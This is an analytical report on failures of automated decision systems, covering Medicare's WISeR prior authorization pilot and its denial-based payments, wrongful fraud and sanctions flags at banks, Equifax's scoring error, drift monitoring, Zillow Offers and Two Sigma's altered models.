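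CMS gave Congress more reassuring figures, saying that initial reports showed the companies deciding requests in anywhere from less than a day to about three days. In a June letter asking for better figures, Rep. DelBene and 30 other members of Congress objected that this seemed to measure only the time until the company decided, not the time until the doctor received a tracking number (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). If so, CMS's figures could be accurate even if doctors waited weeks for that number.

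### Which failures involved AI

Most of these problems would have occurred even if people had reviewed every request without software. A closed portal, a backlog of letters and a late start are failures of planning, staffing and ordinary IT. Waits for tracking numbers depend partly on a government claims system that predates the pilot. Innovaccer's blanket approvals followed a simple fixed rule.

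The denials are the most likely place to find an AI failure, but the evidence is ambiguous. According to EFF, two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. A model may have wrongly marked good requests as doubtful, and clinicians may have agreed with it too readily. Alternatively, doctors new to the process may have left out documents, since the companies can deny a request for technical errors or missing information. If the counts include resubmissions, one patient could account for several denials. Some denials may also have been correct, as CMS chose these services because it suspected that many of the requests would be unjustified.

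CMS could distinguish between these explanations by publishing the reasons for the denials and how often companies reversed them after a resubmission, with and without new documents. In her letter, DelBene asked for some of these figures, including how many denied requests eventually led to a paid claim.

Approval figures from two other states suggest that the companies use their software differently. Humata Health's chief executive told Think Global Health that the company immediately approves 88% of requests in Oklahoma, and that a physician and a nurse review the rest and approve many of them. In Texas, where Cohere Health does the reviews, EFF's lawsuit alleges an initial approval rate of 62%, rising to 84% after human review. If those figures are right, human reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the first stage did not.

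A system designed to approve only the clearest cases and pass on everything else would produce the same figures, so the Texas software was not necessarily wrong 22 times. Think Global Health contrasts the 84% with an approval rate above 92% in Medicare Advantage, but those plans review a much wider range of care, while WISeR covers only services that CMS already distrusted.

AI may also play little part in WISeR. A software engineer at one of the six companies told Think Global Health that its AI performs much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. He also said that CMS employees make the final decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the pilot's rules. Those rules give the decisions to the companies and require Medicare's contractors to follow them. His description of the software is more plausible, since checking whether a file contains the required documents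 doesn't need advanced AI. But he is a single anonymous source, and the other five companies may use very different tools.

The released records do little to settle this. EFF had asked for any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or hallucinations (false statements made up by a language model). EFF's list of what CMS has released includes contracts, status reports, quality measures, cost estimates and 66 companies' applications to take part, but no test results. CMS is still releasing records. The applications may describe the winning companies' technology, but the companies wrote them to get the work. Humata and Cohere both told Think Global Health to ask CMS about the pilot's data, but CMS did not answer the site's questions.

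### How a company earns money from a denial

CMS pays the contractors that normally process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews. It pays a WISeR company for each request it denies, using this formula:

payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

B is the benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid in that area when a patient had the service, excluding the patient's own share. The discount, d, is the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025. The discount keeps companies from being paid for savings Medicare would have made anyway. The company's share is 25%, although earlier reports, including one by Courthouse News, put it at up to 20%. The last term, q, depends on the company's quality score, which covers accuracy and timeliness. The value of q is 1 for scores of at least 85%, 0.95 for scores from 60% to 84%, and 0.9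 for anything lower.

Suppose the benchmark for a procedure is $4,000 and Medicare used to deny 5% of claims for it. A company with a good quality score earns $950 ($4,000 × 0.95 × 0.25) if it denies a request, and one with the worst score earns $855. If the company approves the request, it earns nothing and still pays for the review.

The formula does not account for whether a particular denial was right. The company loses the $950 only if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, or if someone successfully appeals. If the patient gives up, the company keeps the full amount even if the denial was wrong.

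Appealing is unusually hard under these rules. The clinic first has to perform the procedure, bill Medicare knowing it will deny the claim, and then appeal the denial. Many clinics will be reluctant to risk $4,000 this way. A patient who goes without the procedure has no claim to appeal. As in the nursing home disputes, a low number of successful appeals would therefore not show that the denials were correct.

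Resubmitting is easier, which makes it the more important check, but it still takes staff time. According to DelBene's letter, some doctors have spent up to 90 minutes on the phone scheduling a conversation with a reviewer that took place a week or more later.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the design discourages bad denials. Clinicians must confirm each denial, and CMS audits the decisions and takes back the company's payment if an appeal succeeds. A company also gets only one payment per patient for a service, however many times the doctor resubmits, and must pay for reviewing each resubmission. This last rule gives companies a reason to get the first decision right only if they expect the doctor to resubmit rather than give up.

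EFF's criticism is that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% or 10%. The reduction applies to all the company's payments for that quarter, however, so it can cost more than it first appears. Suppose a company correctly denies 1,000 requests for the $4,000 procedure, and compare what it earns if it also issues wrong denials that nobody challenges:

| Wrong denials | Quality score | Payment for the quarter |
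|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% or higher | $950,000 |
| 100 | 85% or higher | $1,045,000 |
| 100 | Below 60% | $940,500 |
| 300 | Below 60% | $1,111,500 |

The reduction cancels the profit from 100 wrong denials only if CMS's audits find enough errors to bring the company's score below 60%. Otherwise, the company keeps an extra $95,000. The reduction never exceeds 10%, so a company that already has the lowest score loses nothing more under the formula if it issues another 200 wrong denials. CMS would then have to rely on its stronger powers, which include withholding payment and removing a company from the pilot.

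Medicare already pays some auditors a share of the overpayments they recover. These auditors work after Medicare has paid the bill, so their mistakes cost doctors and hospitals money but don't stop patients from getting treatment.

None of this shows that a WISeR company has denied care to increase its income. The doctors requesting these services also have a financial interest in getting them approved. But CMS could have removed the companies' incentive to deny requests by paying them a fixed fee for each review, whatever they decided.

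### Evidence of harm to patients

The most detailed public evidence on patients comes from Washington State, where the hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the results. Hanson reports that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks. Yaver interprets the survey as showing that patients waited two to four times as long for the procedure itself. Her interpretation fits better with another finding she cites from Cantwell's report, that approval of routine care took as long as 15 to 20 days. In both accounts, approvals took far longer than the three days CMS expected.

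The survey covers a small number of hospitals, all in the state where Virtix denied more requests than it approved. Hospitals lose income when approvals stall, so they have an interest in the result. The survey can't show how many of the delayed procedures Medicare should have covered, or whether patients' health got worse.

The complaints from Ohio have similar weaknesses, since they came through a feedback form, which people with bad experiences are more likely to fill in. But they describe specific harm, such as patients crying in pain while they waited for treatment of spinal fractures. CMS's letters independently confirm that some companies were slow or sent no decisions, which makes the complaints more credible, though as Hanson points out, the letters don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

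Delays could do more damage if the pilot expands. According to EFF, a June 2025 CMS planning document lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans among the services the agency might add later. An 83-day wait is bad for a knee patient, but it could be fatal for some cancer patients. In April, however, CMS postponed two of the services already planned, deep brain stimulation and a procedure for narrowing of the spine, to allow more time for "operational readiness".

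### The GAO's finding and the votes in Congress

In December 2025, four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress first. GAO concluded that it should have in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, published on 12 May 2026.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, had argued that the notice launching WISeR was only guidance, that the pilot was voluntary, and that it did not change Medicare's coverage rules. GAO replied that participation is voluntary for the technology companies but largely not for doctors, who can only choose between a review before treatment and one afterwards. It found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from Medicare's contractors to companies that use new technology and have a different financial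 incentive. Those changes could affect which claims Medicare pays even if the written criteria stay the same.

GAO's finding concerned procedure. GAO did not find that the companies had wrongly denied care, and it wrote that the pilot's ultimate effects on coverage decisions were unclear.

The finding allowed opponents to seek repeal under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel an agency's rule through a special procedure. The attempt failed in July, when the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal resolution from Senator Ron Wyden. Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reports that the vote followed party lines.

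The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had also moved against the pilot a month earlier, when it approved a spending bill that would bar the government from using federal money to run WISeR or anything like it in traditional Medicare. Olsen (2026), in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, describes this step as another sign of lawmakers' concern. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try to put the ban in the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

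## Fraud and sanctions screening that flags the wrong people

When fraud-screening software marks people as suspicious, they lose the use of a bank account or insurance policy they already have. Banks and insurers screen for fraud because they often bear the loss, and for sanctions because the law forbids them to deal with people on certain government lists. Fraudulent payments and sanctioned customers are very rare, so most alerts concern people who have done nothing wrong, even when the software works well.

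### From an alert to a frozen account

Fraud screening software checks each payment, claim or account against fixed rules, such as a limit on withdrawals far from the customer's home, or scores it with a trained model. Sanctions screening software compares the customer's name, and ideally the date of birth and nationality, with the entries on a sanctions list. A high enough score or a close enough match raises an alert.

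While an alert is unresolved, the firm has to decide whether to let the payment through and check it later, hold that one payment, or freeze the whole account. An investigator should then look at the records, perhaps call the customer, and clear or confirm the alert.

How much a false positive hurts someone depends mostly on the steps that follow it. A cardholder who confirms a purchase by text message within a minute loses little, but a person whose only income goes into a frozen account that nobody is investigating could lose their home.

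### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank screens a million payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its model catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts, or 8%, are fraud. This share is known as the precision of the alerts. If b is the base rate, c the share of fraud the model catches and w the share of honest payments it wrongly flags, then

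precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × w)

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of payments that are fraudulent. The same model would have a precision of 48% if 1% of payments were fraudulent, and 91% if 10% were. A supplier that tested the model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments would measure a precision of 99%, but 92% of the alerts at the bank that bought it would be false.

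The next table shows how the results change with the threshold. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Threshold | Fraud caught | Honest payments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 1,998 | 26% |
| Middle | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Low | 970 | 29,970 | 3% |

If the bank lowers its threshold from high to middle, it stops 200 more frauds and flags 7,992 more honest payments, about 40 for each extra fraud. If it then lowers the threshold from middle to low, it flags about 285 more honest payments for each extra fraud, because it has already caught the obvious cases.

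Suppose each fraud costs the bank $500 and each alert costs $10 to review. Lowering the threshold from high to middle then adds $81,920 in review costs and prevents $100,000 of fraud, so the bank gains. Lowering it from middle to low adds $200,500 and prevents only $35,000 of fraud, so the bank would choose the middle threshold. But if each false alert also causes the customer $5 worth of trouble, the move from high to middle costs $121,880 in total, which is more than the fraud it prevents. The customer's $5 doesn't appear in the bank's accounts, so a bank that bears the fraud losses will tend to flag too many people.

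The cost of reviewing alerts is the main limit on how many customers such a bank flags. If it stops reviewing them, flagging another thousand customers costs it almost nothing.

This arithmetic applies to fixed rules as well as trained models, and the three best-established cases below appear to involve fixed rules or name matching, not AI. In the fourth case, against State Farm, the public record doesn't show what kind of software the insurer used.

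### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America had contracts with 12 states to pay unemployment and other benefits on prepaid debit cards. Cardholders who reported a withdrawal they hadn't made were legally entitled to an investigation. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank stopped investigating many of these reports. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

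Until late September 2020, the bank could investigate a report by comparing where the money was withdrawn with where the cardholder lived, looking at cash machine footage and contacting the cardholder. Reports surged that summer, and on 28 September the bank introduced an automated filter that applied a fixed rule. If a report met any of three indicators, which the CFPB did not disclose, the bank concluded that no error had occurred and froze the account. A person who reported a theft could therefore lose both the stolen money and access to the rest.

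The bank did face real fraud. According to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, a significant number of criminals were receiving benefits and then filing false reports to get more. False reports were therefore probably much more common than fraud in ordinary card payments. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 reports were false. A filter as good as the model above would have flagged 270 of them and only 7 honest reports. A cruder filter that caught the same 270 but flagged 40% of honest reports would have flagged 280 honest ones.

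Nobody outside the bank can tell how precise the filter was. The bank used it to reject about 188,000 reports from people whom the CFPB's order defines as wrongly denied, but the order doesn't give the number of correct rejections. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a "detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable". Reviewing every account may well have been unmanageable, but the bank could have estimated the filter's precision to within about 5 percentage points by investigating a random sample of 400 flagged reports in the old way.

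Around the time of the launch, the bank applied the filter to more than 11,000 reports from Californians that it had already investigated and paid. The filter contradicted the earlier investigation in every case, and the bank accepted the filter's result and took the money back. Some of the original investigations may have been wrong, but 11,000 disagreements gave the bank good reason to check which method was better.

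Frozen accounts couldn't receive new benefits either. Cardholders went weeks, sometimes months, without their money, and the CFPB lists eviction, foreclosure and car repossession among the consequences. In California, the bank generally told people to verify their identity with the state's unemployment agency, without having told the agency about the filter. The agency had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week and was resolving 1% of its calls in August 2020. Until March 2021, the only exception was for people whose hardship complaints reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer or legal aid group, or the media.

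The bank could have discovered this problem within weeks by measuring how long accounts stayed frozen. The measure has to include accounts that are still frozen. If a bank freezes 1,000 accounts and releases ten after three days, the average wait among released accounts is three days, even though the other 990 customers still cannot use the money in their accounts.

In March 2021 the bank replaced the freezes with blocks that cardholders could remove by verifying their identity with the bank itself. In June it stopped rejecting reports based on the filter alone. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Fines Large National Bank*. The CFPB's order forbids the bank to freeze an account or reject a report solely because of an automated filter, but the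 ban covers only prepaid cards that carry unemployment benefits.

### TransUnion's matches to a terrorist list

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealer told him he couldn't buy on credit because he was on the government's "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists* (2021). He was not on it, but the credit reporting agency TransUnion had marked him as a potential match to a US Treasury list of people American companies may not do business with. Oyez, which summarises Supreme Court cases, reports that he and his wife still bought a car that day, but in her name only.

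TransUnion's screening product compared only first and last names, according to Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. This was another fixed rule, and very crude. The advocacy group Public Citizen says other credit agencies didn't rely on names alone.

Comparing birth dates as well as names would have removed nearly all the false matches. Adults' birth dates are spread over about 60 years, or 22,000 days, so of 10,000 other people with a listed person's name, on average fewer than one would share the date of birth. Sanctions lists sometimes give only the year of birth, but matching on that would still reduce the 10,000 to about 170. TransUnion could have found the fault by comparing birth dates in a sample of its alerts, since credit files normally contain them.

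The label "potential match" was accurate in the narrow sense that someone still needed to check the match. But TransUnion in effect left that check to the car dealer, who had little ability to investigate a terrorism alert and a strong reason to refuse the sale.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A jury awarded them $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to $40 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had given to other businesses had suffered a concrete harm and could sue. Writing for the majority, Justice Brett Kavanaugh described the system much as the plaintiffs had, saying that TransUnion had "simply cross-checked" first and last names against the list (quoted in Law & Crime).

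The other 6,332 people, 77% of the class, also had false alerts in their files, but the ruling barred them from claiming damages in federal court because no business had seen the alerts. The ruling was about who could sue and did not endorse the matching. It makes such errors harder to discover through the federal courts.

### Starling Bank's missing names

Starling, a British app-based bank, had the opposite problem. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found in its *Final Notice* (2024) that from July 2017 to January 2023, Starling's software compared individual customers only with sanctioned people who had UK citizenship or residency. These were 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK's list. At least one sanctioned person opened an account. The notice attributes the gap to a misconfigured system and doesn't mention a trained model.

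Starling found the fault after noticing that the system had produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers in seven months. Regular reports on the number of alerts could have revealed this much earlier, but Starling had none. When it reconfigured the system and screened all 3.5 million customers again, it got about 48,000 alerts, or roughly 14 for every 1,000 customers. A bank that signs up thousands of people and gets no alerts should first suspect a fault in its software.

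An even simpler check would have been to run known names through the filter. If Starling had picked one name at random from the list and entered it as a test customer, there was a 98.7% chance that the software would have missed it. But the bank had no formal method for testing the system, either when it introduced the software or later, and no record that anyone had tested it.

The FCA had also warned Starling in writing in March 2021 that the bank was screening customers only against sanctioned people known to live in the UK or have UK links, and had given little justification for accepting the risk. This looks like the same gap that Starling's staff identified as a misconfiguration almost two years later. The warning suggests that some people at the bank knew about the limit and considered it acceptable, although the notice doesn't reconcile the two accounts.

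In July 2022 Starling discovered that another control, separate from its sanctions screening, hadn't updated correctly. This had allowed 294 people to open new accounts after the bank had removed them over financial crime concerns. Here too the bank could have tested the control with names it already had, those of the customers it had removed.

Repairing a filter that misses people creates many false positives. Even if ten of the 48,000 alerts had concerned sanctioned people, ten times the number the FCA confirmed, the precision would have been only 0.02%. Starling also had to recheck nearly 4 million past payments because it had screened them with a tool designed for customers. That produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 40 people about a year. The review found some potential sanctions breaches, which Starling reported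 to the authorities. A bank that switched on a repaired filter without enough reviewers and froze every flagged account would repeat Bank of America's mistake.

The FCA fined Starling £29 million, both for the screening fault and for opening accounts for 49,183 high-risk customers after agreeing not to. The fine therefore doesn't show how seriously the regulator took the screening fault alone. Starling Bank (2024) fully accepted the findings and apologised, so the facts of this case are unusually well established.

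### The State Farm lawsuit

Fraud screening can also burden some groups more than others. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in federal court in Illinois in December 2022, two Black homeowners allege that the insurer's software disproportionately selects Black customers' claims for extra checks. They are suing over disparate impact, not deliberate discrimination.

One of them, Riian Wynn, lost part of her roof in the same storm as a white neighbour who was also insured with State Farm. She alleges that her claim took about three months longer and required dozens more conversations with the company. The broader evidence is a 2021 YouGov survey of State Farm customers in six Midwestern states, described in Huskey's *Class Action Complaint* (2022):

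| | White customers (648) | Black customers (151) |
|---|---|---|
| Received payment within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Had to provide extra paperwork | 46% | 64% |
| Needed three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% |

The gap in paperwork is too large to be due to chance. If the respondents were a random sample, the true difference would probably be between 9 and 27 percentage points. But the reported comparisons don't account for the type or cost of the damage, and customers can't know whether software or an employee decided to ask them for more documents. So although the survey is reasonable evidence that Black customers had a harder time, it is very weak evidence that an algorithm was the reason.

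The complaint alleges the link to machine learning only "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs suspect it but lack direct knowledge. State Farm (2023) objected that the plaintiffs had pointed to an unspecified combination of tools that "somehow" affected Black customers. A State Farm spokesman told Bloomberg Law (*AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag*) that the company was dedicated to "paying what we owe, promptly and courteously".

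The plaintiffs also allege a feedback loop, which is plausible for any model trained on past investigations. Suppose two groups each file 1,000 claims, 20 of them fraudulent. If an insurer investigates a random 10% of the first group's claims and 20% of the second's, it will find about two frauds in the first group and four in the second. A model trained on those results would learn that the second group is twice as risky, although their fraud rates are the same. The insurer can avoid this by investigating the same random share of claims in each group, regardless of what the model recommends.

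State Farm could test the main allegation by comparing how often its software flags honest claims from Black and white customers, and what share of each group's flagged claims are fraudulent. If 10% of flagged claims from white customers were fraudulent but only 4% of those from Black customers were, the software would probably be flagging Black customers on weaker evidence.

In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two of the three claims under the Fair Housing Act but let the third proceed (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2023). She did not find that the software discriminates.

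It is unclear what software the case is about. The plaintiffs mention a product from one of State Farm's suppliers that sorts claims by "predictive modeling or rules-based decision making", which could mean a trained model or a fixed rule. In February 2024 Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". He ordered the parties to identify the tools first. He refused State Farm's request to limit this stage to AI and machine learning because that could leave out other algorithms that do the same job.

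*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Mahon Scoles, 2026) argues that companies can't easily hide their algorithms in such lawsuits, because judges will order disclosure once a case gets past a motion to dismiss. In this case, however, the court granted State Farm a protective order in January 2025 and denied the plaintiffs' request to compel the company to hand over evidence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* reports that the exchange of evidence was still going on as of 19 February 2026, more than three years after the case began. The plaintiffs would need data on all customers' claims to prove a racial disparity, but Harjani's order had left that data for a second phase.

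## Data faults, drift and unnoticed changes

For more than five years, Starling's sanctions filter compared customers with only a small part of the sanctions list, and no one reported a crash. Engineers call this a silent failure, meaning that a system keeps running and gives wrong answers without raising an alarm. Users notice a crash within minutes because they can't work, but a wrong credit score is a three-digit number like any other, so the loan officer who receives it has no reason to doubt it.

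Predictive models are prone to silent failure because they produce an answer for almost any input. If a clerk types an applicant's monthly income into the box for annual income, the model will score him as if he earned a twelfth of his pay, and the result will look like an ordinary refusal. A model that gets correct data can also fail silently because someone altered the model, because the world has changed since its training, or because a firm uses it on people unlike those in its training data.

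### Equifax's fixed date

Lenders buy credit scores from Equifax, one of the three big US credit reporting agencies. Equifax first calculates attributes from a person's credit file, such as the number of recent credit applications or the age of the oldest account. A scoring model then turns these attributes into the score.

On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated attributes for credit scores. Until 8 April, the server calculated some attributes as of a fixed date instead of the current one. The CFPB found in a January 2025 order that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system. Equifax consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings, though it had publicly acknowledged the wrong scores in August 2022.

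Suppose the fixed date was 1 January and a woman had applied for five credit cards in December. In late March, the server would still have counted five applications in the past month instead of zero, which would probably have lowered her score. If a man had made five applications in March, the server might have counted none, making his score too high. The scoring models had not changed, but they were applying their usual weights to wrong numbers.

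Equifax reported altered scores or attributes to third parties for about four million people, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), a law firm's summary. Most of the differences were small. The CFPB's order, which relies on Equifax's own analysis, states that more than 600,000 people had scores that were too low by at least 10 points, including 139,000 whose scores were too low by at least 25.

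Equifax said in 2022 that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more. That is consistent with the CFPB's figure if Equifax counted both rises and falls, in which case up to about 160,000 people had scores that were at least 25 points too high. Some of them may have taken on loans that a lender with the correct score would have refused.

A lower score costs a borrower money only if it crosses one of the lender's cut-offs. If a lender charges more below 680, a fall from 685 to 670 raises the price of the loan, but a fall from 760 to 745 does not. Equifax said that only a small number of people may have received a different decision, and the CFPB said that thousands may have received worse terms; both could be right. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024) describes higher costs for tens of thousands of consumers,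 but this is based on an estimate of 51,000 Pennsylvanians whose scores may have fallen, many of whom may have paid the same price as before.

### Why nobody outside noticed

According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, Equifax discovered the error in March, partly fixed it on 6 April and finished the repair two days later. Lenders heard about it roughly six weeks after the repair, according to an industry source quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), who said Equifax first notified them about a week before 27 May. Equifax was not notifying consumers at that stage.

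Consumers could hardly have found the error themselves. People who suspect a mistake usually check their credit report, and Equifax maintains that the error did not change the reports. The clearest clue would have been an adverse action notice that listed too many recent applications as a reason when the person had made none.

The lenders had more information, but only afterward. The Office of Senator Warren cited a large bank's report that 18% of its applicants had wrong scores, with an average error of 8 points. A loan officer who sees only one score per applicant can't notice an error of that size.

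Equifax could have found the fault before launch by scoring the same files with the old and new code. National Mortgage Professional's source said about 12% of mortgage scores were affected. At that rate, comparing 50 randomly chosen files would have had a 99.8% chance of revealing at least one difference. But if the fixed date was close to the launch date, a comparison made around launch would have shown almost no differences, and the testers would have had to set the server's clock forward a few weeks to see the fault.

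Fixing a coding error doesn't correct the records it has already affected. In the same month, another Equifax coding error duplicated disputed debt-collection entries in 46,400 credit files. The CFPB found that Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November. While removing them, it found 10,000 other duplicates created since the start of 2020. The wrong scores likewise continued to affect loans that lenders had already priced. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that corrected their customers' rates, and dozens did so.

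The CFPB's $15 million penalty (*Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, 2025) covers years of poor handling of consumers' disputes as well as the scoring error. New York settled separately for $725,000, according to National Mortgage News (*Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*). The largest sum is a $100 million class settlement, which a federal court in Georgia preliminarily approved on 17 August 2026. That is about $25 for each of the four million people before legal fees, though only those who file valid claims will share it. Equifax denies any liability. It told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*, 2026) that it has since largely completed a $3 billion overhaul of its technology, data and security.

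### Drift and the population stability index

A model can also become less accurate even when every input is correct and nobody has changed the code. This is called drift, and it takes two forms. The mix of people the model assesses can change, as when a lender starts advertising to students. Or the link between the inputs and the outcome can change, as when rents rise and people with the same income and debts default more often.

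Lenders commonly watch for a changing mix with the population stability index (PSI). They divide applicants into bins, usually by score, and compare the share in each bin now with the share when they built the model:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

The sum runs over all the bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. When a bin grows, both factors are positive, and when it shrinks, both are negative. Every change therefore adds to the total, so growth in one bin can't cancel shrinkage in another. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means the population is stable, and one above 0.25 means it has changed a lot.

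Suppose a lender built its model when 50% of applicants were low risk, 30% medium and 20% high, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%:

| Risk group | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

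The PSI is 0.06, well below the usual alarm threshold, even though the riskiest group has grown by half. If 2% of low-risk applicants default, 5% of medium-risk and 15% of high-risk, the overall default rate among applicants rises from 5.5% to 6.8%. If the lender keeps approving the same share of each group, it should expect nearly a quarter more defaults, yet its dashboard would show no warning. A lender concerned about high-risk applicants should therefore also track that group's share directly.

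The PSI cannot detect the other form of drift. If the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20% while every group's default rate doubles, the PSI is zero. It would also have been poor at detecting Equifax's error, which raised some scores and lowered others. Even if such an error increased the share of applicants in the lowest score band from 20% to 22% and reduced the share in the highest from 20% to 18%, the PSI would be only 0.004.

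A firm can't tell whether the link between inputs and outcomes has changed until it sees the outcomes. A lender may wait a year or more to see who defaults, and it keeps lending in the meantime.

### Zillow's house prices

The property website Zillow had a similar problem with Zillow Offers, a business it started in 2018 to buy homes for cash, renovate them and resell them. Like a mortgage lender, it committed money based on a home's estimated value and learned only months later whether the estimate was right.

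Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021, so it learned the resale price of about one home for every three it bought. On 2 November it announced that it was closing its home-buying business and cutting a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter.

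Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting, saying house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. Zillow also gave a business reason, quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*: at the scale needed for consistent profits, Zillow Offers would have required too much capital and earned too little on it.

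A 2024 court ruling, reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026), summarises a different account from shareholders who sued Zillow. They alleged that Zillow was falling behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster. In their account, purchasing managers used adjustments called overlays to raise the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a quarter. Zillow told investors that better pricing models and strong demand explained the growth. It also cut contractors' rates and the amount of renovation it paid for, so many contractors turned down work and unsold homes piled up.

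By a rough calculation from the figures in the ruling, overlays could account for most of the loss if managers added the alleged maximum of 7% to every offer. A write-down of up to $569 million on nearly 18,000 homes comes to about $32,000 each. Zillow reportedly planned to sell some 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, and a 7% overlay on a $400,000 offer is $28,000. An average overlay of 2% would explain only a quarter of the loss.

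A good forecast of a home's price in three months is little help if the renovation backlog means the company needs six months to sell it. If prices then level off, the loss looks like a forecasting error, even though slow renovation caused much of it.

A buyer can also overpay when its pricing model is right on average. Suppose half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and that owners accept 70% of the high offers but only 30% of the low ones. The buyer then overpays by an average of 2% for the homes it buys. A test on all homes would show no bias, because the bias appears only among completed purchases. The court rulings do not establish how much this cost Zillow. Any firm whose customers can turn down its offers faces the same risk.

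Zillow is therefore a weaker example of drift than its own explanation suggests. The market did change quickly, and the company had reason to know how its model performed. But it also had a reason to blame unpredictable prices rather than managers who overruled the software. If it kept each home's original algorithmic price alongside the final offer, it could compare both with the resale price and separate the model's errors from the managers'. Lenders whose staff can override a score should likewise record both the original score and the final decision.

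The courts haven't settled the matter. In September 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the decision to let the shareholders sue as a class, writing that Zillow's earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired". It did not decide whether the statements were misleading. Zillow had argued that it disclosed the overlays only after the period the lawsuit covers, which presupposes that it used them. The company petitioned the Supreme Court for review on 5 June (U.S. Supreme Court, *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026). Its main argument, according to Real Estate News (2026), is that a later admission counts as a correction only if it directly contradicts what the company said before.

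### Two Sigma's altered models

Zillow's managers allegedly changed the model's prices on the company's instructions. At Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades on forecasts from computer models, an employee changed the models without permission.

In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found that Two Sigma's staff had recognised by March 2019 that the firm's models had weaknesses that could hurt clients' returns, but that the firm didn't deal with them until August 2023. Many employees could edit a database of settings that live models used, so they could alter a model's forecasts after the firm had approved the model. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

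The SEC's case against the employee, Jian Wu, is still an allegation. *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) accuses him of secretly manipulating at least 14 Two Sigma models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu allegedly claimed that the models made original forecasts when they in effect copied those of other Two Sigma models, and collected millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. By November 2021, the firm had known of the weaknesses for more than two and a half years. Federal prosecutors announced criminal charges on the same day as the SEC announced its case.

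A copied forecast can be as accurate as the original and still do damage, because a firm that believes it has two independent forecasts will bet more on them. Suppose Two Sigma placed an equal bet on each of two forecasts, and each bet typically gained or lost $100,000. If the forecasts were independent, their errors would partly cancel, and the combined gain or loss would typically be about $141,000 (√2 × $100,000). If one were a copy of the other, it would be $200,000.

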